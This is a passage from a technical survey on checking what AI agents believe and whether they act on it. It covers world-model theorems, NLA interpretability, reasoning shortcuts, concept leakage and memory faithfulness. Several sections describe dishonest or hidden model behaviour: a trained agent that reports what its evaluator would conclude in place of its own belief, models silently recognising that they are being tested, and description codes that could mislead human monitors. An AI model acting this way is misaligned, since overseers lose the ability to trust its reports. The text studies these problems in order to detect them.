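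The proof assumes that the agent's goals are known and fixed, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In the umbrella example, an agent that assigns rain a probability of 0.2 but loses 20 points for getting wet would also take the umbrella. An observer who didn't know the penalty could not tell whether an agent took the umbrella because it strongly disliked getting wet or because it held the other agent's false belief about hoses.

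A second theorem, from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, applies to agents that can pursue many different goals in the same surroundings. It makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see the current state in full, and it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities that govern the environment never change, and at least two actions are available.
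- The agent follows a fixed rule that takes a goal as input. Goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as a perfect agent would.

The observer then gives the agent either-or goals and notes which option its actions favor. Suppose a cabinet door sticks, so that each pull opens it with probability 0.7. The observer asks the robot to pull ten times and achieve either "more than six successes" or "at most six", and the robot's first action commits it to one option. More than six has a probability of 0.65, so a competent robot picks that. If the dividing line is seven instead, "more than seven" has a probability of only 0.38, so the robot picks "at most seven". The observer can infer from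 where the robot switches that its choices fit a probability of about 0.7.

Richens and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind recovers every transition probability P (the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state) with a limited error:

```
|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

For the sticking door, with δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 if the agent can handle goals with 10 subgoals, 0.07 with 100 and 0.02 with 1,000. The guarantee is much less useful for rare events. If an event's probability is 0.01 and the agent can handle 100 subgoals, the error can be as large as 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the assumptions without having learned that a rare accident is possible. Richens and colleagues also prove that the method recovers nothing useful from agents that are good only at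 achieving immediate results.

An observer can't learn from the theorem where the model is or what form it takes. The theorem would hold both for a neural network and for an enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and history. Researchers had to use probes to find the stored plan in the Sokoban network.

The theorem is also least helpful for finding false beliefs, which are often what an observer is looking for, because it guarantees that the model recovered from a competent agent is close to the truth. An agent that fails at a goal may have a false belief, or it may have the right belief and use it badly. In their experiments, Richens and colleagues still recovered accurate models from agents that fell well short of the required competence, so the method can work for some agents that the proof doesn't cover.

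### Asking the agent

If the agent uses language, an observer can ask it what it believes. But it is hard to train the agent to answer honestly about things its developers can't check, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable, whether or not it is true.

Suppose developers train a household robot to answer the question "Is the cup in the cabinet?" A person watches through a camera and rewards the answers that look right. The robot could learn to report what it believes or what the person will conclude from the camera. Both strategies earn the same reward as long as the camera shows the cabinet accurately. If the camera later freezes on an old picture and the cup falls out, a robot that reports its belief says no, while one that reports the person's conclusion says yes.

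Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of agent an evaluation simulator. They prove that training may produce one instead of an honest agent under these conditions:

- The training rewards the answer that an evaluator considers most probable.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations, but would make some elsewhere.
- The training method does not distinguish between agents that behave optimally in all the training situations.

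If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent could learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. Better labels therefore help, but even perfect labels can't guarantee honesty.

The other assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in practice. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question clearly refers to one of them, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. The third condition in the list leaves the most room for a solution. The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible but not how likely it is, and a real training method may favor one kind of agent, perhaps whichever is simpler to learn, though that might not be the honest one. Developers could also reward an agent partly for what they find in its activations, and the theorem would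 not apply to that method.

### Decoding activations into language

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method for describing a model's activations in words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations from one point in a text and writes a short description. The reconstructor receives only that description and uses it to rebuild the original activations. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt version is close to the original, while also teaching the reconstructor to rebuild more accurately. The NLAs in the paper recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

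Unlike a probe, an NLA does not require anyone to guess the right concept in advance. When an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, even before the message mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

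The researchers also checked some descriptions by altering activations. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the NLA's description mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time.

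Other tests looked for unstated awareness of being evaluated. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA indicated in more than 5% of transcripts that Opus 4.6 recognized it was being tested, and on seven of those ten the model never said so. The rate was 4% for ordinary coding sessions, and the two flagged conversations were both about designing evaluations. These percentages are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

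NLA descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model is reading, and longer training did not make them rarer. Broad themes are more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recur at several points in a text are more likely to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the false statements result from the training goal, which rewards a description for identifying an activation even if the description is false. For example, a verbalizer could write "Tuesday" whenever the robot takes the door to be shut. The reconstructor could learn this code and rebuild the activations perfectly, but a human reader would be misled.

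Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes. Rewording the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction, so the information probably isn't hidden in the exact choice of words. But this test would miss the "Tuesday" code, because "mardi" would work just as well. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which is better evidence that the true claims matter, but the effect was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims. An earlier system by Slava Chalnev had a similar limitation. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

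A verbalizer's output may also include information that the activations don't contain, drawn from the verbalizer's own training or inferences. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports results consistent with this for earlier methods. The risk may be greater with activation oracles, models that answer a specific question about another model's activations, because the question suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that small changes in wording changed their oracles' scores by about ten percentage points.

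In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested how much NLAs help with realistic checks on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. They asked the model about a text's historical period, or its author's age or native language. With almost every phrasing of the question, the model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. This suggests that NLAs can bring out knowledge that a model has but doesn't report.

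NLA descriptions were less useful for finding the cause of a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing gave the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed, then tested whether a judge could tell from the NLA's description that the mark had caused the mistake. Scores on this test stopped improving after 100 of 500 rounds of training, and changes to the method did not help. On two other tests, scores fell with further training even as reconstruction improved. A short final round that rewarded true claims made the descriptions much more accurate, but using that reward throughout training made them vague.

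### What an observer still cannot confirm

Some knowledge-base queries now have rough equivalents for opaque agents. A good probe can look up what the agent currently represents, with some errors, and observers can sometimes trace how it reached a conclusion. In one test, Opus 4.6 was given an arithmetic problem and a code execution tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, and found that a feature for "ends in 91" had outweighed one for "ends in 92". The graph resembles MYCIN's answer to WHY, except that it is an estimate, while MYCIN printed a record of the rules it had used.

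Showing that a belief is absent is much harder. A failed probe may only mean that the observer chose the wrong concept, as with the list of next moves in Sokoban, or that the network stores the information in a form a linear probe can't read. NLAs don't require the observer to choose a concept, but they also miss things. In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet the NLA's output didn't mention this suspicion, even right next to the statement. In another experiment, an NLA trained on one layer revealed a model's hidden motive, but one trained on a later layer did not. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering the secret word from most, but not all, of a set of test models that each conceal one.

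The amount of text an NLA has to write also limits the search. It writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each point it describes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every point in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Even if an NLA covered every point, its descriptions could leave out something that the activations contain. An observer can read all four lines of the household robot's knowledge base and confirm that none of them mentions the color of the door. But nobody has a complete list of what a large network's activations represent, so an observer who finds no sign of a belief can't tell whether the agent lacks it or the search missed it.

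## Checking that a symbol stands for what its label says

Like Smith's Lisp interpreter, the household robot's executor responds only to the shape of its symbols. It would choose the same actions if the designer had written "G0034" everywhere instead of "shut". The label therefore can't show that the symbol tracks which doors are shut, so an observer has to check this separately.

### Labels and random strings

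In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that this problem undermines the reputation of explicit models for being easy to interpret. The essay, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, goes through these steps:

1. A causal graph looks easy to interpret. Wentworth's example is a larger version of the rain and sprinkler graph, with nodes for the season and for how slippery the pavement is.
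2. The mathematics does not depend on the labels. The same graph could describe how the season affects someone's room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's productivity.
3. Someone could therefore replace every label with a random string, and the model would have the same content.
4. To interpret the relabeled graph, an observer would have to find out what each node corresponds to in the world. Researchers face the same task with a neural network when they look for, say, a neuron that responds reliably to trees.
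5. Putting the label "tree" back on a node does not complete the task, because someone still has to check that the node represents trees.

Wentworth concludes that deep learning systems are no less interpretable than logical, probabilistic or causal ones. Deep learning may even have an advantage, since no one is tempted to think they know what an unlabeled neuron means.

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assumes that the program understands, which is what the researcher was supposed to show. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. According to the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), the computer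 scientist Melanie Mitchell later included the lure of such names in a list of fallacies about AI.

Wentworth's five steps are convincing, but they don't fully support the conclusion. Even with random labels, a causal graph shows which variables the agent treats as causes of which others. One reader of the essay imagined researchers discovering that a neural network was performing Bayesian inference over some large graph. That would be a big advance even if nobody knew what the nodes stood for, and a system built as a graph provides this information from the start. Another commenter partly accepted the point. Wentworth's argument shows that an observer must check the labels, but not that the rest of the structure is useless.

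### Who chose the symbols

Another reader replied that deep networks are hard to interpret because they are learned. A network would be interpretable too if someone chose a meaning for every neuron in advance and set the weights to match. Logical and causal models usually seem clearer because people choose the variables before they write the model.

This reply applies to hand-written agents, whose symbols can be wrong only through someone's mistake, such as connecting the door sensor to the wrong variable or never deciding whether a slightly open door counts as shut. In MYCIN, the doctor supplied much of the link between symbols and the world by answering the program's questions, so the symbol for a rod-shaped organism was as reliable as the doctor's understanding of "rod". The reply doesn't apply to a robot whose "shut" symbol comes from a neural network trained on camera images, even if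 a person wrote all the robot's rules.

A participant who works on probabilistic programming defended some learned models as well, arguing that designers can limit a program-learning system to building blocks that people understand, so that the finished program has a readable structure. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) describes one such system. It learns rules from labeled images by combining logical operators with functions that get their answers from a vision-language model, a network that processes both images and text. The paper reports that the readable programs help people detect rules that rely on the wrong features. But the participant's argument covers only the program's structure. Someone still has to check, for example, that a function meant to detect cups does so.

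The labels in ADAM, the Minecraft agent, are more reliable than those in most learned agents. ADAM learns the links in its causal graph, but the game's software supplies the item names, so "log" refers to logs. A household robot has no software that supplies the names of the objects in a room.

Neither reply fully covers a knowledge base written by a language model. No person chose its variables, although the model learned its words from human text and probably uses most of them in their ordinary senses. The random-string argument also works differently here. If someone replaced "log" with a random string in ADAM's graph, the language model that reads the graph could no longer use what it learned about logs, and might choose different actions. The label affects behavior in such an agent, but through weights the observer can't read.

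The same issue arises when a language model answers a fixed set of questions and a simple rule turns the answers into a decision. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers use this design for tasks such as deciding whether an agent may take its next action. An observer can read the questions and the rule, but what each question actually measures depends on how the model answers it.

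### Correct outputs from swapped symbols

In a trained system, the labels can be wrong even when every rule and every output is correct. A simple example uses a rule called XOR, which takes two bits and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A neural network takes two images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1, and outputs a bit for each. The XOR rule then computes the final output from those bits. Developers train the network only on whether the final output is correct, because labeling every symbol by hand is expensive.

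Suppose the network learns to report 1 for every image of a 0, and 0 for every image of a 1.

| Images | Correct output | Bits the network reports | Output of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The network gets every output right while misreading every symbol, because swapping 0 and 1 doesn't change whether two bits match. More training data would not help, since the table already contains every possible case. If the rule added the bits instead, two images of 0 would produce 2 rather than 0, and training would correct the network.

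Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines one as a way of assigning symbols to inputs that fits the training data as well as possible but does not match the true assignment.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained a network on the XOR task 20 times. All 20 runs learned to produce the right outputs, but 11 of them swapped 0 and 1. The networks were also highly confident in the swapped symbols, so an observer could not have used low confidence as a warning.

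This overconfidence arises because most systems of this type estimate each bit separately. When the images differ, a network that represented the ambiguity would give probability 0.5 to (0, 1) and 0.5 to (1, 0). But if a network that estimates the bits separately gives each bit a probability of 0.5, each of the four combinations gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the final output is no better than chance. Such a network can get the output right only by giving one reading all the probability. When van Krieken and colleagues used a network that scored all four combinations together, and changed the training objective, it learned both the right outputs and the right uncertainty.

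An earlier test, in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), used XOR on four bits. All the models did well on the output, but only 50% of their symbols were correct.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its network reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, the car still stops, so training doesn't penalize the mistake. An observer who asks why the car stopped is told "red light" even when there isn't one. Suppose someone then uses the same network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. The network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives toward the person in the road.

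In a 2024 experiment by Umili and others, an agent that learned from rewards had to reach a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door, while avoiding lava. It could collect the two items in either order, so its symbols for "gem" and "pickaxe" could be swapped without reducing the reward. The swap could do harm in a new task that requires only the gem. Umili and colleagues found an extremely high number of possible shortcuts of this kind in the task specifications that researchers commonly use for such agents.

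These results don't show how often shortcuts occur in deployed systems, because researchers chose XOR for its unusual ambiguity. Marconato and colleagues consider the real-world frequency hard to estimate, though they cite many cases in standard benchmarks. They also point out that shortcuts matter to an observer who reads the symbols or a developer who uses them for something else, but not to someone who only wants accurate outputs.

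### Symbols that carry extra information

A symbol can respond to what its label names and also stand for something the label leaves out. Researchers have studied this mostly in concept bottleneck models, in which one network scores a list of named concepts, such as whether a photograph of skin shows streaks, and a final stage uses the scores to give an answer, such as whether the patient has melanoma. Developers usually train the first network on examples in which people have labeled the concepts, so a score is unlikely to track an entirely different concept from the one it is named after.

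However, the scores are often numbers between 0 and 1, which can carry information beyond the label. Suppose a robot's network scores "shut" at 0.91 when the robot is holding a glass and 0.99 when it is holding a metal cup. Both scores count as "shut", but the final stage can use the difference to distinguish the materials. This is called leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model stores the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" and uses it to classify a person as male.

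Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage for a concept i as follows:

```
leakage = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))
```

Here ĉᵢ is the model's score for the concept, cᵢ is the true value, and y is the correct answer to the task. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The measure is above zero if the score contains more information about the answer than the true value does. A similar measure detects scores that contain too much information about other concepts.

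Parisini and colleagues also replaced the models' concept scores with the concepts' true values. If the final stage relied only on what the labels say, this should not make the answers worse. The table compares pairs of models with almost identical accuracy on three artificial datasets. The last column shows how much less accurate each model was when given the true values than a final stage trained on those values.

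| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Loss with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | A | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| TabularToy | B | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 points |
| dSprites | A | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| dSprites | B | 99.2% | 96.5% | 14 points |
| 3dshapes | A | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3dshapes | B | 100% | 100% | 67 points |

On 3dshapes, both models identified every concept correctly, but model B did far worse when given the correct concepts directly, because it had been relying on something else in its scores. Parisini and colleagues chose these pairs to show that ordinary accuracy can miss leakage, so the table doesn't show how common such large losses are. A large loss means that leakage has occurred, but some models leak and still do well with the true values.

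Removing concepts that the task required increased leakage in 14 of the 15 types of model that Parisini and colleagues compared. Leakage also increased in 7 of 9 types when the final stage was too simple for the task. Developers can prevent leakage by training the two stages separately and rounding each score to 0 or 1, but this makes the answers less accurate if the list of concepts is incomplete.

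*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses this drawback to argue for allowing some leakage, pointing out that real lists of concepts are usually incomplete. If a list omits "scales", for example, a model can't reliably identify reptiles unless information about scales reaches the final stage some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model still responds properly when people correct its concepts, and proposes training models to answer well when they receive the true values of all the concepts.

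That defense is reasonable for a developer who wants accurate answers and useful corrections, but less helpful to an observer who wants to know what the scores mean. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions, but this seems too strong. If a model uses only rounded scores from separately trained concepts, an observer can work out exactly how it got its answer from them, even if the answer is wrong because a concept is missing.

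### How an observer can test a label

An observer can test the meaning of a symbol in four ways.

1. Vary the real thing and watch the symbol. For the robot, this means opening and shutting the door while reading the value of "shut", and then leaving the door alone while changing the lighting, the cup and the robot's position. Only moving the door should affect the symbol. Watching the exact score, and not just whether it rounds to 0 or 1, can also reveal leakage.
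2. Test in unfamiliar conditions. The observer of the car could show it a pedestrian at a green light and check which symbol appears. Watching only whether the car stops would reveal nothing. Another option is to use the same symbols with a different rule, as when adding the bits exposes the swap that XOR hides.
3. Label some concepts directly. A person records what is really there in a sample of situations, and the observer compares these records with the symbols.
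4. Look for other meanings that fit the same data. If the rules and the training examples allow more than one, correct outputs can't show which one the network learned.

These tests also work on opaque agents. A probe for "door shut" gets its name from the person who trained it, and may have learned to detect something else that merely accompanied shut doors in the training examples. The observer can check this by opening and shutting the door and watching the probe's output. The test is easier to set up on an explicit agent, because the symbol's label suggests what to vary and the program has a definite value to watch.

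Direct labeling can take very little work in simple cases. When a network reads each digit separately, one labeled image of a 0 is enough to tell whether it has swapped 0 and 1. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) considers a system trained on the sums of two digits. A sum of 10 fits nine pairs of digits, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). Training the system with one labeled image of each digit gives it a way to choose among these pairs, provided that images of the same digit look alike to the network. In Marconato and colleagues' summary of past experiments, training on labeled concepts prevented all shortcuts in several artificial tasks, but not in the driving task. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network could fit the labeled combinations and get the others wrong.

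The labels may be unreliable too. Skirzyński and colleagues examined the ten datasets used most often for concept bottleneck models and found annotator errors or uncertainty in the concept labels of six. A mismatch between the symbol and the label may therefore be the annotator's mistake.

An observer can look for other meanings without labels, and in small cases can do it by hand. One benchmark in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) uses images of the digits 0 to 4 and only four training sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums force the network to read 0 and 1 correctly. But it can get every sum right whether it reads 2, 3 and 4 correctly, as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. An observer who knows this can tell the three readings apart by testing the network on 1 + 3, where the correct reading gives 4 and the two shortcuts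 give 3 and 2.

An incorrect reading that still gives the right answers is easy to miss. Marconato and colleagues suggest training a network on both sums and products. In their example, which pairs 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, they write that only the correct reading of the digits gets both the sums and the products right. But a network that read every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 would still get 9 and 20 for the first pair.

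Software can search more thoroughly. The tool countrss estimates how many shortcuts a task allows, and the method in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) checks whether the rules leave exactly one possible meaning for the symbols. Both need a list of the true concepts and a fixed set of rules. An observer without these can train several networks on the same task and compare their symbols. In van Krieken and colleagues' experiment, comparing all 20 runs would have shown that 11 networks contradicted the other 9. Such disagreement shows that the training did not settle what the symbols mean. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

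Once observers find a shortcut, they can sometimes correct it by renaming the symbols. This works for the XOR network, where "0" always means 1 and "1" always means 0. It doesn't work if the network uses one symbol for two different things, such as pedestrians and red lights, because renaming the symbol would not separate them.

The search is hardest for agents that learn both their symbols and their rules. A network can combine wrong symbols with wrong rules that cancel out the errors, and according to Marconato and colleagues, this can create far more alternatives than wrong symbols alone. Labeling the concepts helps less here because the agent may learn the right symbols but the wrong rules.

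## Checking that stored knowledge decides the action

An observer can read an agent's knowledge correctly, confirm what its symbols stand for, and still not know whether the agent acts on it. Smith's hypothesis separately requires that the readable structures help cause the behavior. To test this, an observer changes one stored item, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the action changes in the way the edited item specifies.

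Suppose the household robot is standing at the shut cabinet with the cup. The observer changes the action in rule 2 from "open the cabinet" to "go to the table" and runs the same situation again. If the robot now goes to the table, rule 2 decides what it does in that situation.

If the robot still opens the cabinet, it may be ignoring rule 2, or another rule may be leading it to open the door. The situation matters too, since changing rule 1 would not affect a robot already at the cabinet. If the robot does something unrelated to the new rule, such as dropping the cup, it is sensitive to the text but isn't following it. Testing meaningless text as well helps distinguish this sensitivity from rule-following.

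*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) explains why a match between an agent's written reasoning and its actions, though easier to check, does not show that the reasoning decided the actions. A faithful agent's actions always match its reasoning, but an agent can also choose an action by some other route and write an explanation that happens to fit. Suppose a self-driving car writes "keep lane" before planning its path. If the text is faithful, overwriting it with "turn right" must make the car turn right, whatever the camera images would otherwise have led it to do.

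### Running the knowledge base directly

The rule that Cao and colleagues added to make their agent open closed containers is part of a system called Kintsugi. Each entry in Kintsugi's knowledge base has a type, which determines what the entry must contain. For example, a rule needs a condition and an action, and an operator lists what an action requires and what it changes. Other entries hold yes-or-no tests of the current situation, facts about objects (a microwave has a door and heats things), and the steps of each kind of task.

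The executor works like the household robot's, but it also records the entries it used for each action. If the task is to heat a cup and put it in a cabinet, the record lists rules for finding the cup, picking it up, going to the microwave, heating the cup, carrying it to the cabinet, opening the cabinet and putting the cup inside. No language model helps choose these actions. Between runs, a language model (GPT-5.5 in the main experiments) reads records of failures and proposes changes to the knowledge base. Another program keeps a change only if the agent does better on the tasks the change was meant to fix and succeeds at least as often on protected tasks.

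Cao and colleagues started with no rules and tested the agent on 134 ALFWorld games. Adding eight rules for moving objects raised the number of solved games from 0 to 41. Two rules for examining objects under a lamp raised it to 59, and three rules for cleaning, heating and cooling raised it to 134. After each round, the agent solved every game of the type the new rules targeted and still solved all the games it had solved before. This is good evidence that the rules determine what the agent does, since only the knowledge base changed between rounds. Cao and colleagues caution that 100% success means the rules cover these games, not that they would work more generally.

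They also removed parts of the finished knowledge base and ran the agent on 120 games.

| Part removed | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 |
| Yes-or-no tests (all set to false) | 0 |
| Facts about objects | 0 |
| Rules for choosing actions | 0 |
| Steps of each kind of task | 40 |
| Operators | 120 |
| Recovery from invalid commands | 120 |

The agent solved every game without any operators. It opens cabinets because of a separate rule for opening closed containers, though a reader of the knowledge base could easily attribute this to the operator specifying that a container must be open before the agent can put something in it. Removing the operators reduced the score on a test of what actions do from 11 out of 11 to 0, so the system had this knowledge but did not need it to solve the games. Removing the recovery entries also made no difference in the games, because they matter only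 after an invalid command. Without them, the agent failed a separate test of that situation.

In another experiment, Cao and colleagues kept the finished knowledge bases fixed and tested four ways for an agent to use them. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, chose the actions in three versions, and the executor chose them in the fourth. TextCraft is a crafting game, and WebShop is a simulated shopping site.

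| How the agent uses the knowledge base | ALFWorld | TextCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without it | 39.5% | 53% | 21% |
| Language model with it in the prompt | 50% | 55% | 47% |
| Language model with tools to look up entries | 97.8% | 97% | 36% |
| Executor runs it directly | 100% | 100% | 52% |

These figures are averages over five runs. A breakdown by task type gives a lower ALFWorld result for the model without the knowledge base, 47 of 134 games (35%).

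GPT-4o often failed even with the right rules in its prompt. It solved 5 of 23 heating tasks without the knowledge base, 8 with it in the prompt and 21 with the lookup tools. It usually failed by choosing a permitted action at the wrong time, such as searching the wrong container when the knowledge base already indicated where to look. An observer who read the knowledge base would therefore have learned much more about the executor's behavior than about GPT-4o's. Newer language models would probably use the prompt better, and success rates don't show how often GPT-4o followed any particular rule.

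On WebShop, however, GPT-4o did better with the knowledge base in its prompt than with the tools. Cao and colleagues suggest this is because shopping involves comparing many products at once, and looking up entries one at a time interrupts the comparison. The executor bought the right product only about half the time. Some of its errors occurred because product descriptions often leave out the deciding feature, not because the executor departed from the stored knowledge.

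Kintsugi also depends on ready-made descriptions of its surroundings. ALFWorld supplies the objects and permitted commands as text, and in the robot experiments the simulator supplies the objects' positions. If one of these descriptions were wrong, the executor's record of the entries it used would not show the mistake.

The executor can contain knowledge too. In one run, GPT-4o proposed the changes instead of GPT-5.5. The agent solved all 134 games with the resulting knowledge base, which held six task descriptions and four general policies but no table of individual learned rules. The executor turned these into actions, so an observer wanting to know why the agent opened a cabinet would have to read the executor's code as well.

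### Language models that read their memory

As Du noted, language-model agents sometimes ignore the records they retrieve. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the contents of such records affect what agents do, using 13 language models and nine benchmarks.

The agents can store full records of successful attempts at earlier tasks, short summaries of the lessons learned, or both. One summary advises adding details to a search that keeps returning unrelated results. Of the four systems tested, ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet use both, ReasoningBank uses only summaries, and G-Memory shares both among a team of agents.

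Zhao and colleagues changed the memories in these ways:

- For full records, they deleted the contents, shuffled the steps, or substituted records of unrelated tasks.
- For summaries, they deleted the contents, inserted error markers into the text, or replaced it with irrelevant remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" or with strings of symbols.

Changing the full records usually reduced success much more than changing the summaries. The table shows results for G-Memory on ALFWorld with Qwen3-235B, a large open model.

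| Change to memory | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| Selected example records replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% |
| Contents of the agents' own records deleted | 71.6% |
| Summaries replaced with symbols | 77.6% |

With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the agents' own records reduced success from 75.4% to 47.0%. Larger models performed better overall but were no more sensitive to the contents of their summaries.

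For ReasoningBank, removing the summaries reduced success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols made little difference and sometimes helped. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may benefit from having a block of text there, almost regardless of its content.

They offer three explanations for the weak effect of summaries. The first is that many summaries are vague or don't fit the current task. In one test, a shopper wanted to know the refund for a canceled order. The agent had a stored summary with the advice not to open an order's details when the total was already visible, so it skipped them and gave a wrong answer. Without the summary, it opened the details and correctly answered $365.42.

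Another explanation is that the model draws mainly on other parts of its prompt. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much each part influenced the output of several Qwen3 models. The summaries had little influence, while the record of the current attempt had the most. Finally, some tasks don't require memory. On one set of factual questions, Qwen3-32B answered 62% correctly with its normal memories and 63% to 65% when either kind of memory was changed.

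The refund example points to a weakness in the study's measure, since the summary clearly affected the agent's action and the effect was harmful. If summaries help on some tasks and hurt on others, changing them could leave the overall success rate almost the same even though the agent acts on them. The experiments show that the contents of summaries add little to success, but not that agents ignore the summaries.

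The changes to the two kinds of memory were also not equally disruptive. A full record of an unrelated task gives the agent a detailed bad example to copy, whereas a remark about art contains no actions to copy. Most of the advice is still legible in the example Zhao and colleagues print of a summary with error markers. A more direct test would be to give the agent a summary with the opposite advice and check whether its next action changed to match.

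Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tests memories one at a time, pointing out that a correct answer doesn't reveal which memory it came from, or whether it came from memory at all. The language model answers a question without the memory, with it, and with an altered copy. Two differences in score determine whether the agent should use the memory:

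```
utility   = score with the memory − score without it
stability = score with the memory − score with the altered copy
```

The method keeps a memory if its utility is above zero and its stability is at least zero. This makes sense for choosing helpful memories, but an observer who wants to test faithfulness needs a stricter rule. A stability of exactly zero means the altered copy helped as much as the original, so the model may not be using what the memory specifies. The method also needs the correct answer to compute the scores, which limits its use outside benchmarks.

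### Robots that write out their reasoning

Some robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A few of these models first write a short text that describes the scene and states a plan. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two such models act on what they write. The models are DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, and Alpamayo 1.5, which drives a car.

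DeepThinkVLA writes a new text before every ten movement steps. In simulated household tasks, 81% of its texts stated an intention to grasp or release something. The gripper then moved as intended in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved by no more than 2 millimeters in the other 76.1%. Many of the cases with little movement may be harmless, since the gripper might already have been closed or the arm might have needed more than ten steps to reach the object. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way. After stating an intention to release, the robot closed its gripper nearly three times as often as it opened it.

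Karnik and colleagues then replaced the text and ran the same 100 episodes again. The last column shows how often the gripper command differed from the original run in the places where they had changed the text.

| Text given to the robot | Success | Gripper commands that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | 0% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
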